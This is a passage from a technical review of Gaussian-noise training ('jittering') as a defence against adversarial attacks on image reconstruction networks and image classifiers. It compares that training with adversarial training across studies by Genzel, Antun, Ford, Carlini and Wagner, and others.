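Two linear layers and a single direction are enough to see this. If the layers have weights a and b, the gain is g = ab. Weight decay penalises a² + b², and the smallest value this can take for a given gain is 2|g|, when |a| = |b|. The cheapest way to keep a gain therefore costs an amount proportional to |g| instead of g². With L layers, the cost becomes L|g|^(2/L). The pressure to shrink a gain, which is the derivative of its cost, changes accordingly:

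| Penalty | Pressure on a gain of 1 | Pressure on a gain of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gain (jittering, Jacobian regularisation) | 2 | 18 |
| Weight decay, two layers | 2 | 2 |
| Weight decay, four layers | 2 | 0.67 |

An adversary exploits the largest gain first, and weight decay in a deep network limits that gain the least. This calculation assumes linear layers. Activation functions and the U-Net's skip connections, which pass information around some of the layers, further weaken the relationship between weights and gains.

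Convolution adds a problem of scale because a convolutional layer applies the same weight at every pixel. The Jacobian therefore contains thousands of copies of a weight that weight decay counts once. If the loss adds up the errors of all pixels, as in the paper's formula, weight decay with the coefficient σ_w² is far weaker than the Jacobian penalty with the same coefficient. Krainovic and colleagues report results for this coefficient, which comes from the linear theory. Tuned weight decay might do better than their result suggests, but I would not expect it to match jittering, because it would still penalize the wrong gains.

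### How much the attack could have missed

The robust risks above were computed with projected gradient ascent, which can underestimate the true worst case but not overestimate it. Krainovic and colleagues report using three ascent steps when measuring computational requirements, but they do not say how many they used for the evaluation or mention random restarts.

A search with only a few gradient steps can fall well short of the worst case, even for a linear estimator. In an example with gains of 1 and 5, an existing error of (1, 0.02) and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the first gradient points almost entirely along the first axis, where nearly all of the existing error lies, even though the second axis has the larger gain. Three steps raise the squared error from 1.00 to 1.23. The true maximum is 1.31, so the search finds about three quarters of the possible increase. If the two gains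 were equal, the first gradient would point in exactly the right direction. A short search is therefore most misleading for estimators with very unequal gains, which deblurring networks are likely to have.

This affects the absolute level of risk more than the comparison between methods. The adversarially trained networks were trained against this type of search and the jittered networks were not, so if the test favours either method, it is probably adversarial training. That makes the tie in denoising more convincing. But the short search may also have weakened the adversarial training, so the baseline that jittering matched may not be the best robust risk a U-Net can achieve. A test with many more steps and random restarts, in both training and evaluation, would show how much this matters.

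The size of the networks is a more serious limitation. These have 120,000 parameters, while image restoration networks often have millions. A small network can't vary much between its training points, so it may be smooth near the data partly because of its limited capacity. A larger one could fit the noisy inputs just as well and still be steep close to the clean measurement. The experiments also used only ℓ2 budgets, so they don't show how well jittered U-Nets would withstand an adversary who can change every pixel by a fixed amount.

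### A test on unrolled networks

*SGD Jittering* contains an independent test of ordinary jittering on unrolled networks, a different type of network that copies the steps of an iterative algorithm. At each step, the network uses the known forward operator to bring the reconstruction closer to the measurement, and then a small neural network corrects the result. The paper covers seismic deconvolution, which recovers the boundaries between layers of rock from recorded echoes, and fastMRI knee scans at fourfold acceleration. The attack was projected gradient ascent with ε = 1, in the units of the data. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

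| Training | Seismic, clean | Seismic, attacked | MRI, clean | MRI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.64 | 28.85 | 28.21 | 25.68 |
| Adversarial | 33.50 | 30.27 | 27.68 | 27.17 |
| Jittering | 32.92 | 30.10 | 28.18 | 25.05 |
| SGD jittering | 35.10 | 29.89 | 28.22 | 26.77 |

On the seismic data, jittering achieved nearly 90 per cent of adversarial training's improvement in decibels. It also lost more accuracy on clean data, 1.72 dB compared with 1.14 dB for adversarial training. In denoising, by contrast, the jittered U-Nets were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones, so jittering's advantage in standard risk does not seem to carry over to other tasks.

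In MRI, jittering's PSNR under attack was 0.63 dB lower than that of standard training, which means about 16 per cent more squared error. Measured by structural similarity, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels, jittering did slightly better than standard training (0.420 compared with 0.382) but much worse than adversarial training (0.549).

This conflicts with the U-Net results on the same collection of scans, where jittering clearly helped. The noise level may explain the difference. Jittering reduced performance on clean MRI data by only 0.03 dB, which suggests that the noise was too weak to change the network much, and a level tuned to the perturbation budget might have worked better. The type of network could also matter, but Genzel and colleagues found jittering particularly helpful for iterative networks, so unrolling alone is unlikely to be the cause.

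The paper's proposed method, SGD jittering, adds fresh noise to the reconstruction at every step and leaves the measurement clean. Under attack, it came within 0.4 dB of adversarial training in both tasks, and it lost no accuracy on clean data. Where the noise enters an unrolled network can therefore matter a great deal. This choice doesn't arise for the linear estimators in the theory.

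## Why studies of reconstruction networks reached different verdicts

The conflicting MRI results are part of an older disagreement about whether reconstruction networks are fragile. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for reconstruction. A year later, Genzel and colleagues tested more than 25 networks and found them about as robust as a classical method. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group ran its attacks and whether the networks were trained with noise.

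### Attacking the classical method as well

Antun and colleagues tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, by searching for small changes to the image or the measurements that would greatly change the reconstruction. Three of the MRI networks produced severe artefacts in response to barely visible changes, and a CT network trained on medical images was moderately unstable. Classical methods based on sparsity reconstructed images from the same perturbed data without such artefacts.

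This comparison favours the classical methods, because the search had tailored every perturbation to a network. Genzel and colleagues instead attacked their classical method, total-variation minimisation, directly. This method looks for the image with the smallest differences between neighbouring pixels among those that agree with the measurements. To get the gradients for the attack, they wrote out its iterative solver as a sequence of steps and differentiated through them.

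The table gives average errors as a percentage of the length of the true signal. "Iterative" means an unrolled network with a U-Net in each iteration. The percentage after each task is the length of the adversary's perturbation relative to that of the noiseless measurement.

| Task and attack | Total variation, clean → attacked | U-Net, clean → attacked | Iterative, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
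| Piecewise constant 1D signals, 6% | 0.0 → 17.2 | 2.5 → 18.3 | 0.5 → 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 10% | 15.3 → 50.9 | 9.8 → 25.1 | 2.5 → 18.1 |
| Ellipses, MRI-type measurements, 8% | 0.4 → 20.7 | 2.9 → 20.4 | 1.5 → 19.0 |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | 8.4 → 13.0 | 8.2 → 9.8 | 7.1 → 9.2 |

Total variation suits the piecewise constant signals perfectly, and the networks roughly matched it there under the strongest attack. The networks did much better on the digit and knee images, which total variation suits less well. In most tasks, the attack took fewer search steps against total variation than against the networks. On the ellipses, for example, it took 250 steps against total variation and 1,000 against the networks. A weaker attack would make total variation look more robust than it is, so this difference does not undermine the result for the networks.

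Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between random and adversarial noise as comparable for all methods, which is true of the difference in error but not of the ratio. For the ellipses at 8 per cent noise, total variation had an error of 5.5 per cent under Gaussian noise and 20.7 per cent under attack, while the iterative network's error rose from 2.5 to 19.0 per cent. The increases are similar, at about 15 and 16 percentage points, but the error grew by a factor of 3.8 for total variation and 7.6 for the network. Error under random noise therefore underestimates error under attack by a larger factor for the networks than for total variation.

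The two studies also got different results when they applied perturbations made for a network to classical methods. In the ellipse experiment, a perturbation made for the iterative network produced the same false ellipses in the total-variation reconstruction. The attack had added ellipse-like features to the data, and any method that fits the data would reproduce them. In the experiments of Antun and colleagues, the classical reconstructions had no such artefacts, so their networks did have weaknesses that the classical methods lacked. The evidence supports their criticism of those networks better than their general conclusion about deep learning.

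Part of the sensitivity comes from the measurements. When Genzel and colleagues sampled the knee scans along parallel lines in frequency space, as in the original fastMRI challenge, reconstructions from both total variation and a network showed line-shaped artefacts under attack. The artefacts were weaker with a radial pattern, even though it recorded only about 17 per cent of the frequencies, compared with 23 per cent for the parallel lines. Parallel lines leave some image features almost unmeasured, which in the linear model means that AU has smaller singular values.

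Robust reconstruction doesn't guarantee that later processing of the image will be robust. Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed digits to a classifier that they had trained without added noise, and attacked the whole chain. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero as the perturbations grew, for every reconstruction method they tested, although the digits remained recognisable to the eye.

### Training with and without noise

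Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier study had been trained without noise. To test whether this could matter, they trained two versions of the iterative network for digits, one with jittering and one without. Each digit has 784 pixels, and the network received 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of all the pixels. The error of the version trained without jittering jumped when the adversarial noise reached about 15 per cent of the length of the measurement vector, while the version trained with jittering showed no such jump.

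They ran a similar comparison for CT with 60 views. A quick classical inversion turned the X-ray data into an image, which a U-Net then cleaned up. Under an attack of 1 per cent, the U-Net trained without noise amplified distortions that were almost imperceptible in its input, while the one trained with noise gave a clearly better image.

These tests show that training with some noise can be much better than training with none, but the tests are small. The error curves for the digits come from a single handwritten 3, and the CT comparison shows one image. Neither test includes adversarial training, so we can't tell from them how close jittering came to the best achievable robustness.

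Training with noise also did not always make a network stable. Antun and colleagues list one of their unstable networks, AUTOMAP, as trained on brain images with white noise added to the frequency data. Under attack, it gradually lost a small heart shape they had inserted into the image. This does not fit the suspicion that missing noise explains the instabilities. The noise may have been too weak, or AUTOMAP's design may have played a part, since it learns the whole inversion from data. But Genzel and colleagues also trained networks with a learned inversion layer, and with jittering these were about as robust as the others.

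In research on inverse problems, an "inverse crime" is a test that uses simulated measurements without the noise that makes the real problem hard, and so allows exact but highly unstable recovery. Genzel and colleagues argue that networks trained on such data likewise learn accurate but unstable rules.

The linear model shows why even a little noise can make a large difference. The best gain for a direction with singular value s is s/(s² + ρ + τ), where ρ + τ is the ratio of total noise variance to signal variance. Without noise, the gain is 1/s, which has no upper limit as s goes to zero. With noise, the gain can never exceed

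1 / (2√(ρ + τ)).

The limit on the gain is 50 if the noise variance is 0.01 per cent of the signal variance, and 5 if it is 1 per cent. Without noise, the gain is unlimited. Very weak noise limits it, but the limit can still be far too high to protect against perturbations of the size an adversary is allowed.

Noiseless data have another weakness when the measurements are redundant. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than random images, so their noiseless measurements occupy only a small part of the 300-dimensional measurement space. Training on them doesn't determine how the network behaves outside that part, just as many matrices had zero standard risk in the noiseless denoising problem. Adding noise moves the training inputs off that part in every direction.

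**Random noise levels.** Genzel and colleagues wanted one network to work at many noise levels, so for each training example they chose the expected length of the noise vector uniformly at random between zero and a maximum M, then drew Gaussian noise of that strength.

For a linear estimator, varying the noise level in this way is the same as jittering at a single level, because only the average noise energy affects its risk. That average is M²/3, so the equivalent fixed noise vector has length M/√3, or about 0.58M. Unlike a linear estimator, a network can estimate from the input how noisy the measurement is, then smooth a noisy one heavily and leave a nearly clean one almost untouched. This helps accuracy but may reduce protection, because a small adversarial perturbation might not look like noise and so might not trigger the smoothing.

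The denoiser of Yan and colleagues lost 6.5 dB under attack, which is consistent with this concern. Its training noise went up to level 25, well above the attack's level of 8. If it had smoothed every image as though the noise level were 25, it would probably have been less affected by the attack but produced blurrier images. This is only a possible explanation, since Yan and colleagues did not compare fixed and random levels. Genzel and colleagues did not compare them either, and their networks held up well despite the random levels.

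### Does the noise in real data help?

Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, and Krainovic and colleagues conclude from their experiments that networks trained on them gain some robustness without extra effort. Genzel and colleagues are more doubtful about MRI because of the way researchers usually produce the training data.

A scanner records all the frequencies, including noise, and an inverse Fourier transform turns this full recording into the target image. In retrospective subsampling, the researcher deletes some of the recorded frequencies and uses the rest as the network's input. The input and target contain the same noise because they come from the same recording, so the input is an exact measurement of the noisy target, with no further noise.

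A single recorded frequency shows what difference this makes. Suppose its true value c has variance 1 and the scanner noise z has variance 0.25. The network sees c + z. For a linear estimator, the best gain depends on the target:

| Target | Best gain |
|---|---|
| The true value, c | 0.8 |
| A second recording with independent noise, c + z′ | 0.8 |
| The same recording, c + z | 1.0 |

Independent noise in the target can't be predicted, so it raises the error by a constant and leaves the best gain unchanged. If the target contains the same noise as the input, the estimator reproduces the noise instead of removing it. Genzel and colleagues are therefore right that retrospective subsampling never trains the network to remove noise from the frequencies it receives.

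But the network must also fill in the frequencies it doesn't receive, and there the natural noise does help. Call the true value of a missing frequency u. The network predicts it from the recorded one as h(c + z), and the target is u + z′. In raw scanner data, the noise at different frequencies is independent to a good approximation, so the expected squared error is

E(hc − u)² + 0.25h² + 0.25.

The middle term equals the penalty that jittering would add. If u = 5c, for example, the best gain is 4 instead of 5. (This calculation is not in either paper.) The noise in retrospectively subsampled data therefore penalises the gains from recorded to missing frequencies, but not the gain of 1 that copies the recorded frequencies. Copying passes on an adversary's perturbation without amplifying it, so the natural noise penalises the gains that are most likely to amplify a perturbation.

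Training with weak noise gives little protection against a strong adversary. When the noise has one-twentieth of the signal's standard deviation (a noise variance of 0.0025), the gain in the example falls only from 5 to 4.99. Such noise can still rule out arbitrary behaviour on inputs far from the noiseless data.

Krainovic and colleagues inferred their conclusion from the benefit of artificial noise, without comparing networks trained on clean and naturally noisy versions of the same data. Their MRI experiment also used retrospectively subsampled scans, and the standard network was still clearly more fragile than the jittered one, so the scanner noise alone was not enough to make it as robust.

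The claim about real data is most reliable when the target is clean or comes from a separate recording. For subsampled scans, it holds only for the part of the image that the network has to fill in. The two groups give much the same practical advice, since Genzel and colleagues also suggest adding simulated noise to real scans.

### A deblurring network that stayed sensitive

Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, attacked networks that are given the blur and networks that have to estimate it, and found state-of-the-art examples of both highly susceptible. They designed some attacks only to spoil the output, while others steered it towards a chosen image.

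Krainovic and colleagues cite one of these results as evidence against jittering. DeepWiener, a network that applies a classical deblurring filter to learned image features, was trained with noise at a constant level but was still sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change at each pixel rather than the total length of the perturbation. The norm, the noise level or the blur could explain the difference from the U-Net results, where jittering helped deblurring a great deal.

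The theory behind jittering assumes an ℓ2 budget, but for deblurring, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries are quite similar. A blur weakens each wave pattern in an image by its own factor, so the perturbations that a deblurring method amplifies most are waves of fine stripes. An ℓ∞ adversary with limit δ can approximate such a wave by adding δ to some stripes and subtracting it from the others. About 81 per cent of the resulting pattern's energy lies in that wave, so the wave's ℓ2 norm can reach about 90 per cent of what an ℓ2 adversary with budget δ√n could achieve.

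For an input with n entries, every perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of δ has an ℓ2 length of at most δ√n. A network that withstands all perturbations up to that ℓ2 length must also withstand the ℓ∞ attack. The norm therefore affects the choice of budget and noise level, but it can't explain much of the sensitivity on its own.

The resulting ℓ2 budget is also larger than a small pixel limit suggests. A limit of 8/255, common in research on classifiers, allows a perturbation with about 0.4 per cent of the image's energy if the mean squared pixel value is 0.25. In the U-Net experiments, a budget of 0.1 per cent visibly damaged the output of the standard deblurring network.

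A constant noise level chosen for accuracy is unlikely to be the best level for robustness. In the U-Net deblurring experiments, the search for a level extended far above the measurement noise. As a rough guide, the linear formula limits the gain to 5 when the signal has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising the noise to 0.05 lowers the limit to 1. A network trained with noise can still amplify perturbations severely if the noise is five times too weak.

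The blur's unequal singular values make isotropic noise suboptimal and raise the noise level that a deblurring network needs. But jittering still removed most of the excess error in the U-Net experiments. On its own, the blur better explains why jittering falls short of adversarial training than why a noise-trained network should remain highly sensitive to worst-case perturbations.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that the noise level was too low for a badly conditioned problem. The architecture could also have contributed, since DeepWiener is quite different from the small U-Nets. A direct test would train DeepWiener at several noise levels and attack each version in both norms. Without such a test, the result is good evidence that training with noise does not guarantee robustness, but it does little to show that well-chosen jittering would fail.

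### Noise inside the iterations of an unrolled network

*SGD Jittering* puts the noise into the steps of an unrolled network instead of the measurement. The name refers to stochastic gradient descent, because the noise makes each step of the reconstruction a noisy gradient step. In the basic version, iteration k computes

x_{k+1} = x_k − η[ Aᵀ(Ax_k − y) + u(x_k) + w_k ],

where η is the step size, u is the neural network and w_k is fresh Gaussian noise. The training loop works as follows:

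1. Take a measurement y, without added noise, and an initial estimate x_0.
2. Run the iteration a fixed number of times, ten in the experiments, drawing a new w_k each time.
3. Compute the squared error of the last estimate against the clean signal.
4. Differentiate through all the iterations and update the parameters of u.

At prediction time the network runs without the w_k.

Ordinary jittering adds one noise vector to the measurement y, and the same vector affects every iteration. Its effect accumulates, so the network has to learn to reconstruct from a persistently wrong measurement. Noise drawn anew at each iteration partly cancels out. The paper argues that this preserves accuracy because the noisy steps are correct on average.

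Fresh noise also has a different effect in weakly measured directions. Noise in y enters each step through Aᵀ, which shrinks it in directions with small singular values, while w_k has the same strength in every direction of the image. As a rough illustration, with ten iterations, a step size of 0.1 and no neural network, measurement noise would need about 23 times as much energy in a direction with s = 0.2 as in one with s = 1 to have the same effect as w_k. In the linear analysis, weak directions should also get more noise, so this could be an advantage over ordinary jittering. The difference disappears when the iterations run to convergence.

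Besides the average-case theorem described in the first section, the paper has a second theorem for denoising. By this theorem, SGD jittering also does at least as well as standard training after small random changes to the signal itself, which change the correct output too.

Both proofs expand the risk as the error without a perturbation plus terms that measure how much the perturbation changes the network's corrections. Similar terms appear in the SGD jittering loss, so minimising that loss should reduce them. Standard training minimises only the error without a perturbation.

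However, the expansion in the average-case proof omits the product of the perturbation e and the change e causes in the corrections. This product represents the network's removal of noise, and it does not average to zero. With one iteration and u(x) = ax, the perturbation contributes (1 − ηa)² times its energy to the error, but the paper's formula gives a factor of 1 + η²a². For ηa = 0.5, the correct factor is 0.25 and the paper's is 1.25. The theorem may still hold in many cases, since training with noise should help against noise, but the proof does not establish it.

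In the denoising test, the network had to recover the point (0, 0) from noisy two-dimensional observations, with 200 training samples. Under attack, SGD jittering and adversarial training both gave tighter clusters of outputs than standard training. This result is weak evidence about robustness, because the true signal never varies. An estimator that always outputs (0, 0) has zero error on every risk measure, with or without an adversary, so any difference between the methods comes from imperfect training.

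The previous section gave the seismic and MRI results for the basic version. The paper repeats the experiments with a proximal version, in which the neural network processes the whole updated image instead of adding a correction. The noise goes into that network's input. The table gives PSNR in decibels, with ε = 1 for the attack.

| Training (proximal version) | Seismic, clean | Seismic, attacked | MRI, clean | MRI, attacked |
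|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.91 | 28.78 | 27.93 | 22.82 |
| Adversarial | 32.99 | 31.44 | 27.20 | 26.78 |
| Ordinary jittering | 33.02 | 30.56 | 24.88 | 24.44 |
| Noise inside the iterations | 35.05 | 29.93 | 28.15 | 27.56 |

On the seismic data, ordinary jittering was more robust than noise inside the iterations, achieving 67 per cent of adversarial training's improvement under attack compared with 43 per cent. It was also more robust in the basic version, but by only 0.2 dB. In both versions, ordinary jittering did about 2 dB worse on clean data than noise inside the iterations, so the choice depends on how much clean accuracy one would give up for robustness.

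In MRI, adding noise inside the iterations did better than ordinary jittering on both measures, and beat adversarial training under attack by 0.78 dB. Adversarial training directly minimises the error under attack, so it should do at least as well on this measure if the search for worst-case perturbations and the training both work well. The result probably reflects imperfect adversarial training as well as the merits of the new method.

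Ordinary jittering had very different effects on the two MRI networks. In the basic version, it barely changed the accuracy on clean scans and did worse than standard training under attack. In the proximal version, it lost 3.05 dB on clean scans but gained 1.62 dB under attack. The paper reports a single noise variance for ordinary jittering in MRI, 0.05, so the same noise was apparently too weak for one network but strong enough to greatly reduce the other's accuracy on clean scans. The researchers chose the noise levels to balance accuracy and robustness, not to minimise the error under attack, so these results don't show the best robustness that ordinary jittering could reach in either network.

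For the basic MRI network, the paper also tests spectral normalisation, which caps the largest gain of every layer. This gave 27.09 dB under attack, close to adversarial training and slightly better than SGD jittering. On clean scans it reached only 27.71 dB, half a decibel less than SGD jittering. The cap protects the network well, as expected, but also restricts what it can represent.

Training with either kind of jittering was almost as fast as standard training. For the basic MRI network, adversarial training with 20 search steps took about 21 times as long as standard training, which matches the N + 1 rule.

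A network that ignores small perturbations may also ignore small parts of the true signal. The paper tested this by adding a faint extra layer of rock to the seismic data. At a magnitude of 0.1, the network trained with SGD jittering recovered the layer, but the adversarially trained network did not. Missing the layer barely changed the average PSNR because the layer was so small. On knee scans with a tumour, a feature absent from the training data, the basic network reached 30.36 dB with SGD jittering, 29.97 dB with ordinary jittering and 27.74 dB with adversarial training.

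Antun and colleagues had already found signs of this trade-off by inserting letters and playing-card symbols into images. A CT network trained only on ellipses lost these details completely, while the Deep MRI network preserved them well despite being highly unstable under tiny perturbations. Among the six networks they tested for both inserted details and tiny perturbations, those that were very stable on one test tended to be very unstable on the other.

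## Image classifiers trained with noise, measured against attacks

Training with Gaussian noise makes image classifiers somewhat harder to fool, but it protects them less than adversarial training with a multi-step search. Some early papers reported much larger benefits, mainly because they tested their networks with weak attacks.

The distance from an image to the nearest input that a classifier mislabels measures the classifier's robustness at that image. The geometry of decision boundaries explains why training with noise should increase this distance, and why the increase tends to be small.

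### Random directions and the nearest boundary

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the shortest perturbation that changes a label with the shortest one that does so along a random direction. For a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, the perturbation along a random direction must be about √n times as long in n dimensions. This is the factor of about 55 found earlier for a linear score on 32 × 32 colour images.

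They also considered an adversary who can search only a random subspace of k dimensions. The factor then falls to √(n/k). An adversary limited to one per cent of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one, and a perturbation of that length may still be invisible in a large photograph.

The same factor holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, at the point where that ball is smallest. Their proof requires this radius to be at least 5n/k times the distance to the boundary, which is more than 15,000 times for a single random direction (k = 1) and n = 3,072.

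They did not estimate this radius for real networks, because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions, so they tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images per network from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. The boundaries near these images therefore behaved as if nearly flat, although the theorem's condition remains unchecked. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other random perturbations, including sparse noise and correlated Gaussian noise.

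A classifier can tolerate strong random noise even when its nearest error is very close to the input. But if the boundary is flat, it must be twice as far away for the classifier to tolerate noise twice as strong. This is the main reason to expect training with noise to help against an adversary.

### From an error rate in noise to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Suppose the boundary is flat and at a distance D from the image. Gaussian noise of level σ has a component perpendicular to the boundary that is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes an error when this component exceeds D. If Φ is the normal distribution function, the error rate is p = Φ(−D/σ), so

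D = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

For a given σ and error rate, the distance to the nearest error does not depend on the dimension n. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this distance is 0.23. For CIFAR-10 images, a typical noise vector at this σ has length 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

The formula also gives the error rate required for a target distance. For D = 0.5 at σ = 0.1, p must be Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, or 10 million noisy images, and a network with this error rate would misclassify about three of them.

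Cross-entropy loss falls as a classifier becomes more confident in its correct answers, so training can keep moving the decision boundary after the classifier stops making errors. But further gains in confidence reduce the loss by less and less, and random noise very rarely produces the inputs an adversary would choose.

Stronger noise reaches a distant boundary more often. The second column of the table comes from the formula. The third gives the accuracy Ford and colleagues measured on noisy CIFAR-10 test images, for a network trained with the same level of noise.

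| Noise level σ | Highest error rate that allows D = 0.5 | Test accuracy in this noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | about 1 in 76 billion | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.04% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.25, an image needs an error rate below 2.3 per cent, which the trainer can easily measure. But at that noise level the network mislabels 37.8 per cent of noisy test images on average. Its accuracy on noisy training images was 99.4 per cent, so it had learned to handle noise on those images but did much worse on new ones. Drawing more noise samples for each training image would probably not close this gap.

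The formula is exact only for a flat boundary. For a curved one, it can underestimate or overestimate D. Suppose a classifier is wrong at every point further than σ√n from the image and right everywhere else. About half of all noisy copies are errors, yet at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 5.5 away. Another classifier might have a tiny pocket of errors right beside the image. Noise almost never lands in it, so p is practically zero, but D is too. This second case is more dangerous for training with noise, because the pocket barely affects the training loss. It is the classifier's version of the distance problem described earlier, where noisy copies lie in a thin shell far outside the adversary's ball.

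A related result holds for every classifier, including those with curved boundaries. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is p, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. With 1 per cent errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. The result applies to attacks on images that are already noisy, so for clean images the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error has to be established by experiment.

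### What noise training achieved in experiments

For each test image, Ford and colleagues estimated the noise level that causes a 1 per cent error rate and the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient ascent could find, up to a limit of 1. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the flat-boundary formula. Training with noise of up to σ = 0.4 raised both numbers on average, and so did adversarial training, which they examined only on CIFAR-10.

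Noise training had the larger effect on the tolerated noise level, and adversarial training on the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than its noise tolerance would predict. This would be expected if adversarial training's search concentrates on the parts of the boundary closest to the image, while noise training affects the whole boundary at once.

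In a separate test with 100 attack steps, adversarial training again gave more protection than noise training, whose benefit Ford and colleagues describe as moderate. This may be because many images remain close to an error even after noise training. In a network they trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40 per cent of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 under that noise. By the flat-boundary formula, the nearest error for these images is at most 0.31 away, so an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could make the network misclassify all of them.

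Training with noise can work very well against a small enough budget. The clearest case is *When Adversarial Examples Are Excusable* (2022), which reports 92.84 per cent accuracy under attack for a classifier trained with noise of σ = 0.08, compared with 12.86 per cent without noise. The ℓ2 budget was 0.15, less than twice σ. If the decision boundary is flat, an image can withstand this budget when its error rate in the training noise is below about 3 per cent. Images that the attack can flip have higher error rates than this, so the relevant errors occur often during training.

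The paper's explanation for this success is less convincing. It compares the set of training images to a balloon that noise inflates, so that small perturbations fall inside it. But the noise vectors have an expected length of 4.8, so the noisy images lie in a thin shell around each original, far outside the perturbation budget. The protection must come from how the network behaves between the image and the shell. Other studies found nearly flat decision boundaries, which makes it plausible that the network often classifies images in this region correctly.

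The attacks that still succeeded also looked different, concentrating on a meaningful part of the image. They tended to succeed on images that were harder to recognise even before the attack.

Tests with random corruptions can rank training methods differently from tests with an adversary. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark with corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. Average accuracy was 76.3 per cent for standard training, 80.9 for adversarial training and 81.2 for noise training with σ up to 0.1. Noise training was slightly ahead of adversarial training here but behind it in the adversarial tests. Despite its higher average, noise training reached only 19.4 per cent under the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 55.3 for adversarial training and 85.7 for standard training.

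### A defence from 2017 and the attack that followed

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed Gaussian noise as a defence in its own right. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only one direction per image, whereas noise covers many directions and takes almost no computation. They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They combined this with an activation function with an upper limit, so that perturbations can't keep growing from layer to layer.

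Their main test used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They increased the perturbation in small steps until the predicted label changed, then divided the length of the perturbation by the length of the image. On MNIST, the average ratio rose from 0.202 for the standard network to 0.440 with noise training. Adversarial training reached only 0.226, but this was a weak form of the method that trained on single-step FGSM perturbations.

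They also used stronger attacks, but only by transfer, meaning that they computed the perturbed images on a different, undefended network and then tested the defended one on them. Even so, the CIFAR-10 results were less favourable than the paper's conclusions. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, a slower method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, accuracy was 77.8 per cent for the undefended network and 76.6 per cent with noise training. Noise training raised accuracy under FGSM from 51.6 to 60.0 per cent, but lowered it by about one point under the three more elaborate attacks.

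Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description, because they could not get the code, and attacked it directly. For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(best other score − score of t, 0)

over the perturbed image x′. The first term keeps the perturbation short, and the second is zero once the network prefers t. A binary search finds a suitable weight c. The scores are the network's outputs before their conversion into probabilities.

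The attack succeeded on every image. This alone shows little about the defence, because the attack has no fixed limit on perturbation length and any useful classifier fails if the perturbation is long enough. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbations is more informative. Carlini and Wagner measured it on 1,000 test images, using randomly chosen wrong labels as targets.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
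|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Limited activation function only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise alone increased the distance to the boundary by 30 per cent on MNIST and 18 per cent on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say adversarial training increases it significantly more, but they give no figure. When measured with FGSM, the same noise level had appeared to more than double robustness on MNIST. The networks and the exact measures differ, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from the attack. FGSM perturbs unimportant pixels as much as important ones, so it can greatly overestimate the distance.

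The use of random target labels also makes the distances in the table overestimate D for all four types of training, because the nearest error may have a different label. Ford and colleagues give an extreme example. For one photograph of a panda, an attack aimed at the label "miniature poodle" found an error at a distance of 0.189, while an attack with no target label found one at 0.024.

The gain on CIFAR-10 may have been so small because the noise was too weak. With σ = 0.05, the average boundary distance of 0.56 is more than 11 standard deviations, so noise would cross a flat boundary at that distance less than once in 10²⁸ draws. The nearest boundaries are closer than this average, but training would still have included few of the errors that the attack used. Stronger noise might have given more protection but lowered accuracy.

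Gaussian augmentation remained in use after the re-evaluation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, lists it among the defences and presents its independence from any particular attack as an important advantage. That independence saves computation, but it also means the noise misses the directions an adversary would choose.

### Logit pairing and misleading gradients

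Another cheap defence combined noise with a penalty on the network's scores, also called logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed two main versions:

- Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training when an image and its perturbed copy get different scores.
- Clean logit pairing needs no attack. It draws random pairs of training images, with Gaussian noise on them, and penalises differences between their scores, even if the images belong to different classes.

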